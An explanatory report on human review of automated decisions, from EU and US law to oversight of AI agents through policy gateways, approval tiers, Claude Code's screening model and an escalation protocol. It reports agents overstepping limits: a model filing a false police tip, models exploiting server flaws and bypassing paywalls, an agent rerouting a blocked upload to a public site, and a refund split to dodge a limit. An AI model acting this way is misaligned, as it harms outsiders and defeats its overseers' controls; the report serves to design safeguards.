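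One of the proposed amendments to the GDPR would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make refusals easier to automate, although the applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states wanted to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and that talks with the other EU institutions would come next. Until those talks produce a law, Article 22 applies as it did in the SCHUFA case.

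### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Companies there can now make most automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or political opinions, which might cover a ban based on someone's political posts.

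The British law is clearer than Article 22 about reviewers who merely click "agree". A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and companies must consider how far profiling determined the result. A minister can define the phrase further by regulation. For a user with a disabled account, the practical difference from the EU may be small, because both laws let a platform ban first and provide human intervention afterwards if it can show that its contract with users makes automated bans necessary.

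American federal law doesn't generally require platforms to have a person review what they remove. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed as expression, so a law requiring human review of every appeal would probably face a constitutional challenge.

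Government agencies have heavier duties than online platforms. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before stopping their payments. This is stronger than Article 20 of the DSA, which provides for review only after a platform has acted.

Some states have begun to regulate automated decisions by private companies. California's privacy rules, which companies must follow from January 2027, cover areas such as jobs, loans and housing but not ordinary moderation. They treat a person as involved only if that person can interpret the machine's output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble those that seemed to help reviewers in experiments. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that called for human review of some appeals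 where technically feasible, but postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

American law can also encourage human review indirectly. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four images as child abuse material because their hashes matched known files, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open them because he would learn more than Google had. Other appeals courts have been more permissive, but the ruling gives companies a reason to have someone look at images before reporting them.

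### Enforcement so far

Regulators have done little to test the DSA's requirement for human involvement in appeals. The first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not concern appeals. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, lists the violations as misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and poor access to data for researchers.

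Meta's appeals process has received more attention. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the European Commission provisionally concluded that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, because users could neither explain why they disagreed nor submit evidence. Officials cited in heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* said they had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms and that people with blocked Facebook pages had great difficulty appealing.

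Meta offered changes, and the European Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives Meta four months to comply, until the end of March 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will have a text box for their explanation and can attach up to three files. The option to report illegal content will be at most two clicks away, compared with 11 to 20 before.

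This is an improvement for the photographer, who could explain the sarcasm and attach the other posts from that morning. Mark could have attached the nurse's request if Google had offered the same form. But the reported changes don't cover who reads what users send. They partly answer the Oversight Board's complaint about software repeating its decision on the same information, because users could add new information. The Commission also didn't settle what Article 20(6) requires, because it accepted commitments instead of issuing a final decision.

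The DSA may also create a need for human reviewers by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to do this for scam adverts (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It suggested remedies including better training and resources for human reviewers, even though scams are among the areas where the case for automation is strongest. The findings are provisional, and Meta can still contest them. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

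Independent dispute bodies give users another chance to challenge a platform's decision, but few have used them. heise online's *50 million times right* reports that these bodies handled just over 1,800 disputes with platforms in the first half of 2025 and that users won 52% of those concluded. Platforms have to engage with the bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. People who pursue a case that far probably have stronger complaints than most, so the 52% is weak evidence about complaints in general.

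The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Article 20(6) requires a person to be involved in every complaint. A good test case would involve a user who loses an account, sends a detailed explanation and receives a refusal seconds later. The judges would need to know whether anyone opened the complaint, what that person could see and whether they had the authority to restore the account. The notice sent to the user is unlikely to contain this information, so the case could depend on what the platform chose to log.

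## What changes when the policy governs the actions of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as an email account, a payment system or a computer's command line. A company that runs one has to apply its policy before the agent sends, pays, deletes or publishes anything. In content moderation, a photograph is usually already online when the platform reviews it, and the platform can remove or restore it later. But if a reviewer wrongly approves an agent's email with a customer list attached, the company can't take the list back once the agent sends it.

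Default deny, which blocks any action that no rule permits, suits agents, though it makes little sense for a social network. People who receive an agent's email or payment may not know that software sent it, so a company can't count on appeals to reveal its mistakes.

### A refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a $640 coat. The shop's AI support agent looks up the order and requests the refund, but it has no direct access to the payment system. The request first goes to a gateway, where a policy engine running Cedar code checks each request before execution and can send high-impact ones to a person. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes this arrangement.

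The agent supplies the order number, the amount and the card to refund. The gateway adds what the customer paid, the delivery date and any earlier refunds. It should take these facts from the shop's records and not from the agent, which may have misread the order or followed instructions hidden in the customer's message.

The shop's policy allows automatic refunds of up to $50 in total per order, to the original card. Larger refunds need approval. No refund may exceed what the customer paid or go to a different card.

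| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| $40 to the original card, because the coat arrived late | Allow |
| $640 to the original card | Ask a person |
| $640 to a different card | Deny |

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the gateway has to provide the middle result by pausing the request. The policy also needs the words "in total", because if the $50 limit applied to each request separately, the agent could refund the whole coat in 13 payments of about $49 without any employee seeing them.

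If an employee approves the $640, the gateway should check the policy again before paying, because the customer's bank may have reversed the charge in the meantime. It also has to check that the payment matches what the employee saw, because otherwise the agent could change the card number after the approval.

### Which actions should wait for a person?

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agent actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to staff, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS also recommends filtering out policy violations before they reach a reviewer. This in effect adds a fourth tier of forbidden actions, which is useful because a tired reviewer might otherwise approve something that is never acceptable.

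The table's entries are judgements based on how reversible an action is and on its reach, meaning who and what it affects. Reach matters even when an action is easy to reverse. A company can take down a web page with the wrong prices in a minute, but thousands of people may already have read it.

| Reach | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own workspace | Automatic: draft an email | Approval: delete files that have no backup |
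| The company's shared systems | Automatic, with notice to staff: reschedule a delivery | Approval: delete customer records |
| People outside the company | Approval: publish a price list | Approval: pay a supplier. Forbidden: send customer data to an unknown address |

By this table, even the $40 refund should wait for approval, since the shop may never get the money back. The earlier cost rule justifies an exception. If the agent is right about 99% of refunds, a $40 refund has an expected loss of $0.40, which is less than the $0.50 cost of a review. The two are equal at $50, the limit the shop set. The shop also needs a daily limit, because an agent can issue refunds much faster than a person can, and 1,000 mistaken $40 refunds would cost $40,000.

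The same command can belong in different tiers depending on where it sends data. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but uploading it to a public site might expose passwords. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, checks which kind of destination it is uploading to before it sends the code, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company running an agent shouldn't rely on the agent to pick the tier, because an agent can mistake a shared database for a test copy.

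Claude Code's tiers follow much the same logic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files freely, and can edit files inside the project because programmers can review and undo the changes. In the newer "auto mode", a separate language model screens most other actions, including nearly all commands that could affect other systems. There are some actions the screening model should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

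### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky action. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them, much as doctors stop reading prescription warnings. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving the command did no damage. The screening model classified the same commands.

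| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the model missed. The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

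The testers may have been less careful than programmers whose own work was at risk, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But its figures on ordinary users support the same conclusion. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

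Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work. They may have rejected many of those plans for reasons other than safety, but they had evidently read them. A company might therefore get more from human attention by asking people to approve one plan and a few irreversible steps than by asking them to approve every command.

### How well does the screening model work?

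The model screens actions in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again with written reasoning. Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose the model screens 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The fast filter alone would stop about nine of the ten but also block some 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight and block 40 harmless ones. If the company sent all the fast filter's flags to people, nearly 99% of the flagged actions would be harmless, and the reviewers would soon be approving everything again. Using both stages, and so missing one more dangerous action, may be the better choice for ordinary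 programming, but not for work on a payroll database.

The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

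Anthropic gives the screening model the user's messages and the agent's commands, but removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the model to a bad decision. AWS recommends giving human reviewers the agent's reasoning along with the action, its likely impact and what the agent has done so far. People in earlier experiments often accepted an AI's bad suggestion when it came with a reason, so a company might show reviewers the other information first and the agent's reasoning only on request.

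Screening also has to withstand prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the agents themselves. OpenAI's Codex, a rival programming agent with its own automatic review, let 5.83% through, although OpenAI has since updated it.

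Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that this review works only if the reviewer hasn't already clicked through 50 routine requests that day.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism

When an action needs a person, the company has to decide what the agent may do while it waits, whom to ask and what answers to accept. Sato (2026) proposes a detailed procedure in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. The current version dates from 5 September 2026 and expires in March 2027.

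Under the proposal, a controller separate from the agent enforces the rules, so the agent can't skip them. When the $640 refund needs approval, the controller puts the case into a waiting state and rejects every attempt to change the order. The agent can still read the order and plan its next step, but it can't issue store credit instead while the manager decides.

The controller then contacts the first person on an ordered list. If the message can't get through, it tries the next person immediately. If the message arrives but the first person's time runs out, the next person should receive the request within 30 seconds. Whoever responds can choose from six decisions:

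| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Approve | Refund the $640 |
| Approve with constraints | Refund it, but only if the payment starts within an hour |
| Redirect | Offer an exchange instead |
| Terminate | End the agent's session and cancel its authority |
| Defer | Take more time, once per person |
| Approve with payment | Buy more computing capacity for an agent that is running out |

A plain "no" is missing from the list. Sato allows "no" only when the controller is asking someone to clarify or confirm an action, and notes that its status is unsettled. The refund would probably count as a confirmation, but the omission is strange in a system meant to let people stop things.

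After the manager approves the refund, the policy engine evaluates it again and can still deny it. In this respect, the manager's approval is weaker than an override on a social network. Sato reasons that the manager decides whether the refund is appropriate, while the policy determines whether anyone may issue it. If the policy is wrong, somebody has to change it, which is safer but slower than letting the manager override it.

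The manager signs the decision electronically. The signature covers the case number but not the amount or the card, so anyone relying on it must also check the original request, which the controller has signed. The controller rejects any attempt to use the same decision twice.

Sato requires a written reason for ending an agent's session and for approving actions in medicine, aviation and nuclear operations. The reason is optional for ordinary approvals. The controller checks that the manager has filled in the required fields but not whether the reason makes sense, so this record can fill up with entries like "context", just as a moderation log can. An employee also has to write more to shut down a misbehaving agent than to let it continue.

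The proposal includes a rule to limit approval fatigue. The controller scores each approver on signs such as how quickly they decide and how often they give the same answer. If the score falls below 0.40 and another warning sign appears, such as three approvals in under ten seconds each, the controller stops accepting that person's approvals, by default for 30 minutes. In Sato's example, a purchasing agent sends an employee 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the employee's time per decision drops from 45 seconds to under three.

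Speed is an imperfect sign of carelessness, because an experienced employee may need only five seconds for a routine refund. Planted test requests would show more directly whether the employee is still catching mistakes. The pause also doesn't reduce the number of requests. At the rate in Sato's example, about 16 more would arrive during the half hour, and they would either wait or go to the next person. The company would do better to find out why its agent needs permission every two minutes.

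### When nobody answers

Suppose the refund request arrives at 11 p.m. and nobody on the list responds. Sato requires the company to choose in advance whether the controller then suspends the case, which is the default, or ends the agent's session. AWS likewise recommends a time limit, a second reviewer and a safe fallback. When the screening model keeps blocking Claude Code's actions, the system asks the user, but it ends the run if the agent is working where nobody can answer.

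When a reviewer doesn't respond, treating the silence as approval can save money if delay is expensive. Suppose a shop's agent is right about 99% of refunds, and making a customer wait until morning costs the shop $2 in goodwill. Paying a $640 refund without review has an expected loss of $6.40, so the shop should wait. For a $120 refund, the expected loss is $1.20, which justifies a $0.50 review during the day but not a $2 wait at night. But dishonest customers may notice that claims succeed at 11 p.m., and the agent would then be right much less often at that hour. Sato allows automatic approval after one person's time to respond runs out, but never for high-value actions or where the policy itself requires a person.

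Sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent alerts staff to a payment that looks fraudulent and nobody responds, the payment may go through before morning. The company should authorize the agent in advance to take a provisional measure, such as holding the payment until 9 a.m., and leave the decision to close the account to a person.

Attackers can also exploit the waiting state. By making an agent ask for help repeatedly, they can freeze orders or overwhelm staff with requests, so Sato requires limits on how often one session can ask for help.

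### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, and published a report two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

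The test's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them apparently hadn't thought of a police tip line, just as the people in Hart's example who banned vehicles from a park hadn't thought of toy cars. A gateway that let the model read pages but blocked all submissions would have stopped the tip without anyone foreseeing it.

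The 81 days matter because nobody outside Anthropic was likely to find the mistake. The police had the tip in their records but had no reason to connect it with an AI company. A log of the test would have helped only if someone had searched it for submissions to outside websites, and software could run that search every day.

In other cases in Anthropic's report, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Models also exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to get data that its owners charged for. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions, and said it was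 changing how it trains its models.

### Failing instead of finding a way around

Microsoft proposed a rule against this sort of persistence a month before Anthropic's report. In September 2026, it published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft was asking for feedback on the draft (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*) and had not yet used it in training.

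The rule would apply directly to a model that gets around a paywall. It would not clearly have prevented the police tip, because the instructions contained no rule against submitting forms. Training a model to follow a code only makes violations less likely, so a company would still need a gateway for actions where it can't accept a mistake.

Deciding what counts as a workaround can be difficult. When Claude Code's screening model blocks an action, the system instructs the agent to find a safer approach but not to get around the block. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The screening model stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do. Saving the report on the user's own computer would have been a reasonable alternative, since it would not have exposed the report to anyone new.

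Splitting the shop's $640 refund into 13 small payments would be a workaround even if each were within the limit. The agent should instead tell the customer that the refund needs approval and leave the request open. Leaving it open counts as failing the task, at least until morning, so the shop shouldn't judge its agent only by how many refunds it completes.
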